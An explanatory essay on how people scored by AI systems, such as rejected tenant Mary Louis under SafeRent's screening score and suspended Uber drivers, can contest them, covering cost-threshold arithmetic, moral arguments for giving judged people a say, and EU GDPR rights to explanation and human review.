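# How people judged by AI systems can influence or challenge them, and whether it works

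## People judged by AI systems they do not control

Organisations use AI systems to score prospective tenants and borrowers, rank job applicants, flag benefit claims for investigation and suspend drivers from ride-hailing apps. The people being judged, known as decision subjects, do not operate these systems, rarely help choose them, and may first hear of them after an unfavourable decision. Lawmakers, researchers and trade unions have tried several ways of giving decision subjects standing, which means a recognised position from which to demand reasons, get a hearing, or have a decision or a whole system changed. Whether these measures make the systems serve people better is a separate question from whether people feel fairly treated.

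### A rejected tenant and three parties

In spring 2021, Mary Louis, a Massachusetts woman with a housing voucher, applied for an apartment in a complex run by Metropolitan Management Group. The voucher, a public subsidy paid directly to the landlord, covered about 69% of her rent. Metropolitan screened tenants with software from SafeRent Solutions that turned credit history, overdue accounts, bankruptcies and eviction records into a score between 200 and 800. SafeRent left the voucher out of the calculation. Louis scored below the required minimum, which was 443 according to a press article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI.

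She wrote back offering landlord references to show that she had paid her rent on time for at least 16 years. Metropolitan replied that it did "not accept appeals" and could not override the screening. The apartment she took instead cost $200 more a month and was in a worse area, according to the complaint that the National Consumer Law Center (2022) filed on her behalf. These are the plaintiff's claims. The federal judge in the case, Kelley (2023), repeated most of them in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* as allegations, which a court must accept as true at that stage. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that SafeRent later settled without admitting fault.

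The EU's AI Act defines terms for two of the three parties. Under its definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system "under its authority". The Act did not govern the case, but in its terms SafeRent would be the provider and Metropolitan the deployer. None of the article's 68 definitions is for the person whom a system assesses, in this case Louis. The phrase "affected persons" appears in the definition of AI literacy, and "subject" means somebody who takes part in a real-world test.

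The provider and the deployer of an AI system can each blame the other for a decision. Metropolitan told Louis that the screening service had denied her tenancy, but SafeRent's service, as Fortune (2024) described it, scored applicants and left the decision to the landlord. According to the plaintiffs, both were partly responsible because SafeRent controlled the formula and the landlord chose the minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated scores. An applicant who wants a lower minimum therefore has to ask the landlord, but the landlord cannot change the formula if she objects that it leaves out vouchers.

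Platform workers also belong in this group, because although a driver uses the app, she has no authority over the software that rates and suspends her. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 825 million euros over such software. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber could automatically suspend drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings it deemed too low, and drivers with persistently low ratings could permanently lose their accounts. The authority found that Uber had neither informed drivers properly nor given them adequate human review. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal.

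Social media account holders, like the drivers, do not operate the model that ranks or removes their posts. Publishers that depend on a search engine are in the same position. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of independent Turkish news outlets that lost 60–80% of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms.

The share of AI harm that falls on non-users is hard to measure. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) classified the groups harmed in the AI Incident Database. Members of the public in situations they could not avoid, such as crossing a border, were harmed in 39% of incidents and users in 35%, with some overlap. For generative AI, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most publicly reported incidents hurt people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. Neither count separates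 people judged by AI systems from other non-users who were harmed, such as deepfake victims.

### How a system can serve its deployer well and its subjects badly

A scoring system can obviously treat people badly by being wrong about them, but it can also do so without making any error.

Suppose a landlord has a good estimate, p, of the risk that an applicant will be a bad tenant. Accepting her has an expected cost of p × (cost of a bad tenant). Rejecting her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong rejection), because a rejection is a mistake only if she would have been a good tenant. The landlord does best by rejecting her whenever the first figure exceeds the second. This follows the standard rule of cost-sensitive decision-making, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001) put the rule in general form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

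Now suppose a bad tenant costs the landlord 10 and wrongly rejecting a good one costs it 1, say a week's vacancy. The landlord rejects when 10p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/11, or about 9%. In general, the threshold is 1/(1 + β), where β is the ratio of the first cost to the second. The same expression appears in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which is about allocating donor kidneys.

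A wrong rejection also hurts the applicant, who may face weeks of searching, a more expensive apartment and a longer commute. If her loss is 9 and the rule adds it to the landlord's loss of 1, the total loss from a wrong rejection is 10. The condition becomes 10p > 10(1 − p), and the threshold moves to 50% even though the estimate p is the same.

Among 100 applicants who each carry a 20% risk, 80 would be good tenants. Accepting all 100 would cost the landlord 20 × 10 = 200, while rejecting them would cost it 80 × 1 = 80, so it rejects them. The 80 good tenants then lose another 720 in total. For any risk between 9% and 50%, rejecting applicants is better for the landlord but worse for the landlord and applicants combined. A more accurate model would not help, because the estimates in the example are already accurate. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) makes the general point that even with a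 perfectly calibrated model (one whose 20% risks come true 20% of the time), the best decision depends on whose gains and losses are counted.

The example is simplified and its numbers are invented. If apartments are scarce, rejecting one applicant makes room for another, whose gain offsets part of the loss of 9. The landlord may also overestimate its own loss. If a voucher pays 69% of the rent and unpaid rent is the landlord's only loss, a bad tenant costs it 3.1 instead of 10, and its own threshold rises to about 24%. This is roughly the complaint about SafeRent's score, and a landlord could accept it purely out of self-interest. But experience may not correct the mistake, because the landlord never learns which rejected applicants would have been good tenants.

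Whether the applicant's loss ought to count is a moral question. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats the choice of threshold as an ethical decision that belongs to the decision-maker, and considers only challenges that accept that choice. An applicant who objects to the landlord's 9% threshold gains nothing from such a challenge if her 20% risk was estimated correctly, because the landlord made no error by that standard.

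Deployers sometimes bear part of the subject's loss. If a share s of it comes back to the landlord through lawsuits, fines, bad press or conscience, the landlord loses 1 + 9s from a wrong rejection, and the threshold becomes (1 + 9s)/(11 + 9s). If s is one third, the threshold is about 29%. Conscience matters here. Professionals interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) brought up possible harm to patients and legal clients. Such worries may make them hesitate to adopt a tool, though their organisations' interest in cutting costs also affects the choice.

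Company filings give a rough idea of how much of this harm becomes a cost to the company. US-listed companies must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would care about, so harm to other people should appear in their filings once it threatens to cost the company money. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not do so in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 58% of incidents where they supplied the system, but in 24% where they only deployed it. In a group of risk types that includes discrimination, privacy and employment, the share of incidents with no disclosure fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since then. The study measured disclosures, not costs, and a harm can be serious for the person but too small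 for a very large company to report. Still, the figures for deployers fit the landlord example better than the idea that harm to subjects automatically becomes a cost to the company.

### Four mechanisms

Four mechanisms might change the threshold, or at least catch the errors. They differ in who acts, when they act, and whether the deployer must abide by the result.

| Mechanism | Who acts | When | Does the result bind the deployer? |
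|---|---|---|---|
| Contestation | The decision subject, or someone on her behalf | Usually after a decision, occasionally before a system goes live | Only if the reviewer has the power to reverse it |
| Explanation duty | The deployer | With the decision, or afterwards on request | It must give reasons but need not change anything |
| Consultation | The deployer asks; affected people or their representatives answer | During design, before purchase or in use | No |
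| Collective bargaining | Workers' representatives and the employer or platform | Before a system comes in, or when an agreement is up for renewal | Yes, once both sides have agreed |

Contestation means challenging a decision, or the system behind it, as wrong or unjustified. It differs from recourse, in which a person accepts the decision and changes her own circumstances, for example by paying off a debt before she applies again. Metropolitan offered Louis only recourse when it invited her to re-apply once she thought the screening would come out differently. A working appeal requires more than an address for complaints. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model by Lyons and colleagues in which five steps follow a decision: notice of the decision, notice that the person may contest it, an explanation, a channel for starting the challenge, and finally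 a review. If any step is missing, the others are of little use. For example, a driver who does not know why Uber suspended her has little to put in an appeal.

This is why laws often combine a duty to explain a decision with a right to contest it, although a law can require only the explanation. A landlord that writes "your score was 430 and we require 443" has explained its decision without agreeing to reconsider it.

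Consultation and bargaining address a system's rules instead of its individual results, so people can use them to contest a threshold that no single applicant could dispute as an error. After consulting people, however, a deployer is free to change nothing. Consultation also tends to involve the people who use a system to make decisions more often than the people subject to those decisions. In a review of participatory AI projects, *RelAItionship Building* (2025), 24 projects had involved the first group and 14 the second. Bargaining has more force but requires organised workers and an employer or platform to negotiate with, which excludes rental applicants, patients and most benefit claimants. Works councils, the elected employee bodies found in several European countries, combine elements of both, with a right to be consulted on most matters and a right to withhold consent on some.

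### What it would mean for a mechanism to work

Studies of these mechanisms measure at least four different things, and a good result on one is no guarantee of the next.

Perceived fairness is how fair people think the process or result is. Correction means reversing a wrong decision about a particular person. System change means changing the model, the data, the threshold or the rules for using them. The last outcome is a change in who gains and who loses, such as who gets the apartments, shifts or treatment and who is harmed by mistakes.

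The SafeRent case shows that reversing one decision and changing the system are separate outcomes. A second plaintiff, Monica Douglas, had applied to a different landlord that also used SafeRent's score. Her first appeal failed, but the landlord accepted her after she tried again with help from a local housing group. Her successful appeal did not change how SafeRent scored later applicants. Louis never got her apartment, but her lawsuit did change the system. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the settlement that the court approved in November 2024 provided up to $2.275 million and barred SafeRent for at least five years from giving landlords scores or accept-or-decline recommendations on voucher holders, unless civil rights experts had validated the model. This may not have helped more voucher holders find homes, because landlords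 still receive background information on each applicant and can reject people for poor credit records without a score.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different outcomes. Moral argument can settle which outcomes a deployer owes people, but not how to achieve them. Statutes establish what deployers must do, and audits check whether they do it. If an audit finds that people aren't being notified of decisions, appeals will probably be rare, but notice alone doesn't correct a decision. Like the landlord example, mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, including who would gain, and they are only as reliable as those assumptions.

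Experiments are best suited to studying perceived fairness, because researchers can randomly give similar people different explanations or appeal routes and compare their reactions. But most participants have nothing at stake, and someone who has lost her income may react differently from someone paid to imagine losing it. Appeal records come from real decisions and show directly whether those decisions were corrected, but overturn rates can be misleading. If ten people in a thousand appeal and eight win, the overturn rate is 80%, but the deployer has corrected only eight decisions. These results are weak evidence about the other 990, because people who appeal are unlikely to be typical.

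The evidence on system change is mostly case histories of scandals, lawsuits and consultation exercises. These can trace how a complaint or a meeting led to an altered rule, but researchers hear about challenges that made news far more often than about those that changed nothing. Collective agreements are better documented because the text records what the employer promised. Finding out whether workers benefited requires comparing pay, hours or dismissals before and after the agreement, preferably against a similar workplace that had none.

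## Moral arguments for giving judged people a say, and objections

Metropolitan gave Mary Louis no appeal, no way to question SafeRent's formula and no influence over the minimum score. Whether it wronged her depends on why a judged person should have a say. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four main reasons: the decision affected her, the landlord owed her reasons for it, the landlord had power over her, and she knew things about her case that the landlord did not. These reasons support different remedies, and all four face serious objections.

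### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle comes from democratic theory, where philosophers use it to work out who belongs in an electorate. Applied to a scoring system, the argument runs:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it.
2. The choice of a formula and a minimum score affects the interests of the people scored.
3. So the people scored should be able to influence that choice.

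*The Right to AI* (2025) applies the principle to systems that affect who gets loans and university places. It concludes that citizens must have a right to deliberate on how data is used, what algorithms are designed to achieve and how people can seek redress.

The first premise looks too strong. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, yet none of them is entitled to a vote on it, because the decision is hers. A landlord can say the same about its apartment. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) partly answers this by arguing that laws against discrimination and unfair treatment of consumers already limit what firms may do in housing, employment, education and credit, and for those purposes make those firms agents of the public. But being answerable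 to the public, which could act through a regulator, doesn't yet make the landlord answerable to Louis.

It is also hard to say who is affected. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, describes a 2007 argument by Robert Goodin. Suppose a town can build a road that would matter only to drivers or do something else that would matter only to parents. Who is actually affected depends on what the town decides, so nobody can know whom to include until it has decided. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any of the options could affect. Since money and time can always go to some other purpose, that is nearly everybody, and he accepted that, ideally, almost everyone on earth would have a vote on almost every decision. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends a narrower version, limited to people who are actually affected. Lagerspetz objects that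 once Goodin admits his ideal is unworkable, the principle no longer helps anyone decide whom to include.

Goodin thought that including too many people did no harm, because voters with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that such voters often act on prejudice, or on a wish to control how others live. In a town-wide ballot on whether landlords must accept voucher holders, for example, voucher holders could not safely assume that the votes of unaffected residents would cancel out.

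One remedy, which Angell and Huseby (2020) argue for in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, is to weight each person's vote in proportion to how much the decision affects her compared with others. They imagine three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail by two to one if votes are equal but pass if votes are weighted, so that everyone gets what matters most to her.

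The landlord example from the previous section shows how much this leaves open. A bad tenant cost the landlord 10, and wrongly rejecting a good one cost the landlord 1 and the applicant 9. If applicants each carry a risk p, accepting them costs the landlord 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 more per applicant than rejecting them. The good tenants among them gain 9(1 − p) per applicant. If votes match these stakes, the applicants win when 9(1 − p) > 11p − 1, that is, when p is below 50%, the same threshold that came from adding up both sides' losses. But people who would turn out to be bad tenants want the apartment too. If their stake is also 9, the condition becomes 9 > 11p − 1, and the threshold rises to about 91%. So somebody must decide before the vote whose interests count, and for how much. As Lagerspetz points out, people mostly disagree about those questions in politics.

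Weighting could also favour the rich, who own more things that a decision can affect. Angell and Huseby reply that having a large sum of money at stake isn't necessarily a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. That may be right, but it again requires a neutral party to measure the interests. Without one, influence tends to go to whoever is organised. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023 represented corporate interests. The same paper cites research in which residents with little experience of algorithmic systems quickly assessed and criticised them once researchers had brought them into the discussion. If groups that are rarely heard lack access more than ability, a deployer should recruit them instead of waiting for comments. Recruitment won't reach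 everyone who could be harmed, though, because nobody can invite next year's applicants or the tenants whose rent will go up to cover other people's arrears.

Lagerspetz ends with a weaker, presumptive right to be heard, perhaps through consultation, an appeal or a lawsuit. He observes that firms, hospitals and universities often hear affected groups through representatives without giving every individual an equal vote. The objections have much less force against this version, mainly because it is less demanding.

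Even the strong version can't show that a scoring system ought to exist. Goodin stresses in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that the principle covers only who should vote on matters that we should settle by voting, and that other principles must determine which matters those are. A score that ignored vouchers could still be unjust even if voucher holders voted for it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray describe using the principle as a "tripwire", a modest use that fits this limit well. When a decision damages somebody's important interests and she has no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate, and we may find that she needs a firm legal right more than a vote.

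### Reasons that a person can use

Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, argued in *The Right to Justification* (2007) that people have a basic right to be given reasons for the rules they live under. The reasons must be reciprocal, so nobody may claim a privilege they deny to others or assume that others share their values. The reasons must also be general, so they have to answer the objections of everyone affected. A landlord who defends a 9% threshold by saying that it saves money would have to accept that a bank may refuse him a mortgage on the same basis, however much the refusal harms him.

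A landlord could apply that test without speaking to any applicant. Lagerspetz notices the same problem in a related principle of Jürgen Habermas's, under which a rule is valid if everyone affected could accept it in a rational discussion, whether or not one takes place. Forst tries to solve this problem by insisting that people must be able to demand the justification in practice. His theory therefore needs institutions that let them do so, but it leaves the design of those institutions fairly open.

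Kate Vredenburgh has worked out the argument for automated decisions in more detail. She builds on T. M. Scanlon, not on Forst, but Scanlon's test is similar: an arrangement must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. The argument of Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, can be put like this:

1. Some institutions control important goods such as jobs and credit, and people can't realistically avoid dealing with them.
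2. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can put their interests forward, adapt to the rules and get mistakes corrected. She calls this informed self-advocacy.
3. People can't do these things unless they know the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Providing that information costs no more than people can reasonably be asked to bear.
5. So people have a right to it.

The explanation she has in mind, which is less technical than its name suggests, consists of the main rules, the reasons for them, and general information about what people can do to meet them. Louis would have learned that the score drew on her credit history and overdue accounts because these supposedly predict unpaid rent. Louis could then have replied that a public agency paid most of her rent.

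Even if a system were so accurate that nobody needed to correct mistakes about individuals, people would still need to know its rules to plan around them, and they could still object to the rules themselves. The landlord in the earlier example made no estimation errors, but applicants had good reason to object to his threshold.

A stronger form of the worry is that explanation makes systems less accurate. Cordasco and Véliz argue that this happens in open-ended decisions, where the criteria have to be discovered along the way, as perhaps when choosing a research director. An explanation that people can rely on and check ties the decision-maker to stated criteria, which may not be the best ones. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, and that when people are owed a full explanation, it is for reasons of legality, fairness and trust. Their argument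 seems right about some appointments, but it is much weaker for a tenant score with a fixed formula and a published cut-off.

Another objection, from Taylor (2023) in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is that the explanations that would satisfy the moral reasons for wanting them are hard, and perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified account of a complex model can mislead people into thinking they understand it, but replies that rough rules are often enough. For example, an Australian welfare agency calculated debts by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Once people with seasonal work knew this, they could show that their debts were wrong without seeing how the system had handled their own files. She would rule out opaque procedures altogether where an institution imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements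 and people have no chance to understand how to comply.

The weakest step in Vredenburgh's argument is her claim that people need explanations even where auditors look for unfairness. It rests on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Employers that used personality tests turned him down every time, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants with the same small piece of evidence would not have seen its significance, so they need the reasons behind the test. But Behm had a lawyer to help him, which most applicants lack. A regulator with access to everyone's results could have helped people who never suspected anything, and few applicants could have judged an employer's reasons for using the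 test anyway. Vredenburgh partly concedes this by proposing free experts who would advise people and look for patterns across their cases. Those experts would do much of an auditor's work, but people could go to them directly.

Two other accounts base the duty on something else. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people consideration, which involves duties about both what the decision-makers believe and how they act. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and that counts heavily against opaque systems. A landlord who doesn't know how a score works can't tell whether it reflects an applicant's situation. On this view, he wrongs her by how he decides, so he could put it right by considering her properly, without giving her any say. According to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation,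 in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Seth Lazar starts instead from the power to govern, and argues that the public must be able to know about such power and challenge it if need be. The deployer would then have to explain the system publicly, because a private letter to each rejected applicant wouldn't inform the public.

### Power that nobody can challenge

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes with him, because the master could do so whenever he liked. Freedom as non-domination means that nobody has this sort of unchecked power over you. Citizens can't consent to every decision in advance, so their protection is the ability to contest decisions effectively afterwards. Pettit called a system built around this ability "contestatory democracy". On this view, if the deployer of an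 AI system can shut people out of housing or work at its own discretion, it dominates them until they can contest what it does.

A landlord who scores everyone correctly may still change the formula tomorrow, so accuracy is no defence here. A better defence is that applicants can go elsewhere. If a city has hundreds of landlords who choose tenants in different ways, no single landlord has much power over anyone, and competition may protect applicants better than an appeal would. This defence fails when landlords use the same score, as Louis's and Monica Douglas's landlords did.

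Pettit set three conditions for effective contestation. Decisions must rest on reasons that people can dispute, people need a channel for disputing them, and some forum must hear the dispute properly and respond. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways contestation can fail: people get no reasons, reasons without the evidence to check them, evidence but no forum, a forum without standards, or a ruling that changes nothing. Telling someone that her risk score was 0.73 partly explains the decision but gives her nothing to test. Stewart proposes letting people resubmit their cases with altered inputs to see whether the result changes. Louis could have entered a lower rent to reflect her voucher, and if the score had stayed the same, she would have had evidence that it didn't account for what she actually had to pay.

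Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart acknowledges that we can't tell from this gap how much evidence helps. Strong cases are more likely to reach court and to win disclosure. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, which is already a sign of a good case. The six cases against online platforms are more informative about the limits of evidence. The challengers had full access but lost all six because US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

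Pettit's view allows regulators a large role, since an ombudsman or a tenants' association can contest a decision on somebody's behalf. But the people affected must be able to start the process. If a regulator acts only when it chooses to, it may do a lot of good, but the people it protects depend on its goodwill as well as the landlord's.

The same standard helps with the worry that giving people a say lends respectability to a system that should not exist, a charge critics have made against real consultation projects. An appeals office that can correct a score but can't question the use of scoring leaves most of the landlord's power intact, and may make that power harder to see. So a forum counts for little unless it has power over the system itself, including whether the system is used at all. Even that power might not be enough for some decisions. *Bearing the Moral Weight* argues that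 where fundamental interests such as life and liberty are at stake, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to own the decision. If so, a right of appeal wouldn't make it acceptable to hand such a decision to a machine.

### What judged people know

The last argument, which doesn't rely on a theory of freedom or dignity, is that people know facts about themselves that a deployer doesn't, and some of those facts would change its decision. A hearing is one way to collect them, so a deployer should hold one whenever the harm from the mistakes it prevents outweighs the time and money it takes.

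American courts have reasoned partly in this way about public benefits. Bellovin's *Contestability* recounts how New York City stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing, which led to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Supreme Court required the city to disclose its evidence so that recipients could show it was untrue, and to let them speak in person because many couldn't prepare a good written case. In a later case, Michigan denied Walter Barry assistance because a database wrongly listed him as wanted for a serious crime, the kind of error that the person concerned is well placed to spot. A federal court found that the state had denied him due process.

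*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) turned the reasoning into a test. The government had ended George Eldridge's disability benefits without a prior hearing. To decide whether it owed him one, the Supreme Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far the extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

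Lawyers often take the test to mean, roughly, that a safeguard is due when the loss from an error, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of error, exceeds the safeguard's cost, though the Court gave no such formula. Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that disability decisions rested largely on medical reports, that a hearing beforehand would add little to these, and that he could have a full hearing later. The parties disagreed about the error rate. The reversal rate was 58.6% among decisions that people had appealed at one stage, but only 3.3% overall.

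Constitutional due process binds the government, so the test didn't apply to Metropolitan. As a moral test it applies to anyone, but applying it one case at a time biases it against expensive inquiries. *Technological Due Process* (2008), by the American law professor Danielle Citron, points out that a fault in software recurs in every similar case, so the benefits of investigating one person's complaint may far exceed the cost. Citron also argued that programmers in effect make new rules when they translate policy into code, without the public notice and comment that rule-making normally requires. In Colorado's benefits system, they had encoded more than 900 rules incorrectly. She proposed keeping records of how a system reached each decision, requiring hearing officers to explain why they relied on it, and involving the public in testing the software. Individual hearings alone would not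 have been enough, because claimants can hardly challenge a mistranslated rule they don't know about.

One objection is that people being judged want to win, whatever the truth. A bad tenant will also say that she pays on time. This matters less when the evidence is hard to fake. Take the 100 applicants from the earlier example, 80 of them good tenants and 20 bad, and suppose that 90% of the good ones can produce a convincing reference from a former landlord but only 30% of the bad ones can. Then 78 people produce one, of whom 6 are bad. Their risk is 7.7%, below the landlord's threshold of 9%, so he accepts them. The hearing improved his decision even though all 78 wanted the apartment. He would have learned nothing from the references if every applicant could produce one.

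Refusing all appeals can suit a landlord even when appeals would make decisions more accurate. In the example, rejecting all 100 applicants cost him 80. Accepting those with references costs him 68, made up of 60 for the 6 bad tenants and 8 for the 8 good ones he still rejects. He saves only 12, while the 72 good tenants he now accepts avoid losses of 648. Checking 78 references is worthwhile for him only if each check costs less than about 0.15, or roughly a day's vacancy if 1 stands for a week's. If the applicants' losses are counted too, checking is worthwhile up to about 8.5 per reference. Scarce apartments would again shrink the benefit.

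Some people in the example lose out. The 22 without references now look much riskier than before, at 64%, although 8 of them are good tenants. Some may be young, or recent immigrants, or people who left a home to escape violence. Hearings favor people with the time and ability to document their case, which is why *Goldberg*'s requirement that the procedure fit the people who will use it matters so much. An auditor could find out whether a score works badly for a whole group, including people who never complain. But an auditor wouldn't know that Louis had paid her rent on time for 16 years, because somebody has to ask individuals for facts like that.

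### What each argument would require

Applied to Louis, the arguments overlap on individual treatment and divide over the minimum score.

| Ground for a say | What Metropolitan would owe Louis | Would she have influence over the minimum score? |
|---|---|---|
| She is affected | A hearing, at least | Yes in the strong version, in proportion to her stake; in the weak version she could only state her view |
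| She can demand reasons | The main rules, the reasons for them and a way to correct mistakes | Some, because the landlord must take her interests into account, though she has no claim to an equal vote |
| She is owed consideration | A decision that properly considers her situation | No |
| The landlord has power over her | A challenge before somebody who can overrule the landlord | Yes, by contesting it, alone or through a representative |
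| She has useful information | A chance to submit her rent record, if this prevents enough harm to justify its cost | Only if applicants know something about its effects that the landlord doesn't |

The case for giving people individual reasons and a chance to correct errors is the strongest, because several independent arguments support it and most of the objections don't defeat it. It does little for an applicant whose 20% risk estimate is correct and who objects to the 9% threshold. She has to argue that her losses should count when the landlord sets the rule, or that he should not be able to set it unchecked. Neither claim requires applicants to choose the threshold themselves. A tenants' association could negotiate it or a legislature could impose it, as long as applicants had some real means of influencing whichever body did so.

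## Legal rights to notice, explanation and human review

Most laws on automated decisions follow the less demanding of the moral arguments. These laws entitle the person judged to reasons and a chance to correct mistakes, but they let the deployer set the threshold. Several apply only when no human took part in the decision.

### What EU data protection law offers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. AI deployers and credit bureaus are usually controllers. The two most relevant provisions both appear in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA.

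Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU Court of Justice reads this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

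Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask whether a controller makes such decisions about her and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Someone whose online loan application failed could use these rights in this order:

1. She asks the lender, and any credit bureau it used, for her data and an explanation. They normally have a month to answer and can't charge for a first copy.
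2. If the data are wrong, she has them corrected.
3. She asks for a person to look at the decision, gives her side and contests it.
4. If that fails, she complains to the data protection authority, as the French Uber drivers did, or sues. She can claim compensation for any damage.

The third step is the weak point because the GDPR doesn't say what would make a challenge succeed. If an applicant's data is accurate and the risk estimate of 20% is sound, a conscientious human reviewer may apply the same 9% threshold as the machine and reach the same decision.

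Other laws sometimes supply the missing standard. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, uses credit as an example. Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since November 2026, lenders must base a credit check on relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, and may not take it from social networks. A borrower whose lender ignored part of her income can therefore argue that the lender broke a rule, which is a much stronger argument than saying it should have been more lenient.

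### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to say what information it used in the calculation or how it was weighted, claiming this was a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so she went to court.

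If SCHUFA was right that only the lender decides, people in her position are left without an explanation. The bureau doesn't owe them one because it has decided nothing, and the lender can't give one because it doesn't know how the score works. Mary Louis had much the same problem with Metropolitan and SafeRent.

The Court of Justice closed this gap by holding that a "decision" can be any act that significantly affects someone, including the calculation of a score. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. When a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision, and the ban in Article 22 applies to the bureau unless an exception applies. Under EU law, SafeRent's score would very probably have been the decision in Louis's case, because Metropolitan treated it as final.

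The Court gave no figure for "strongly", so it is hard to say whether a bank that refuses six in ten low scorers meets that test. It also left the German court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

A deployer can still try to avoid Article 22 by adding a human to the process. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that token human involvement has never been enough, since the person needs the training and authority to depart from the machine's suggestion. But on a widely held view, a genuine check of each case took the decision outside Article 22, even if the checker tended to defer to the machine (automation bias). The right to human review is therefore strongest where no human has looked at the case, and people may lose that right if an employee briefly checks their case before the decision.

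### What an explanation has to contain

According to the second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and in 2019 a court confirmed that the company had broken the GDPR. The company gave her nothing further. When she tried to have the court's decision enforced, the city of Vienna replied that the company had already done enough, and she had to sue again. The information she did have suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

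Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people any right to an explanation, because the text mentions explanations only in its preamble (*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, 2026). The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a "genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can contest the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union then set out what counts as an adequate explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in concise and plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't refuse on the grounds that the system is too complex. A formula or a description of every computational step isn't enough either, because few people could follow it. According to the Court's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it might be enough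 to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

If SafeRent had been under this duty, it might have told Louis that her score would have been 450 instead of 430 without two overdue accounts (these numbers are invented). That explanation would have helped her with recourse, but the list of data used would have been more useful for a challenge, because she could have seen that her voucher wasn't on it.

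CK would still have had trouble checking whether the explanation was true. An expert in her case had proposed disclosing the formula, her value on each factor, and the scores the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after hers. With those she could have tested the company's account. The Court didn't adopt this list, but it held that CK could check her own data through the ordinary right of access, and that the company had to explain why the result it reported differed from the one it used. This helps CK, but someone given a false but consistent explanation would have no such discrepancy to point to.

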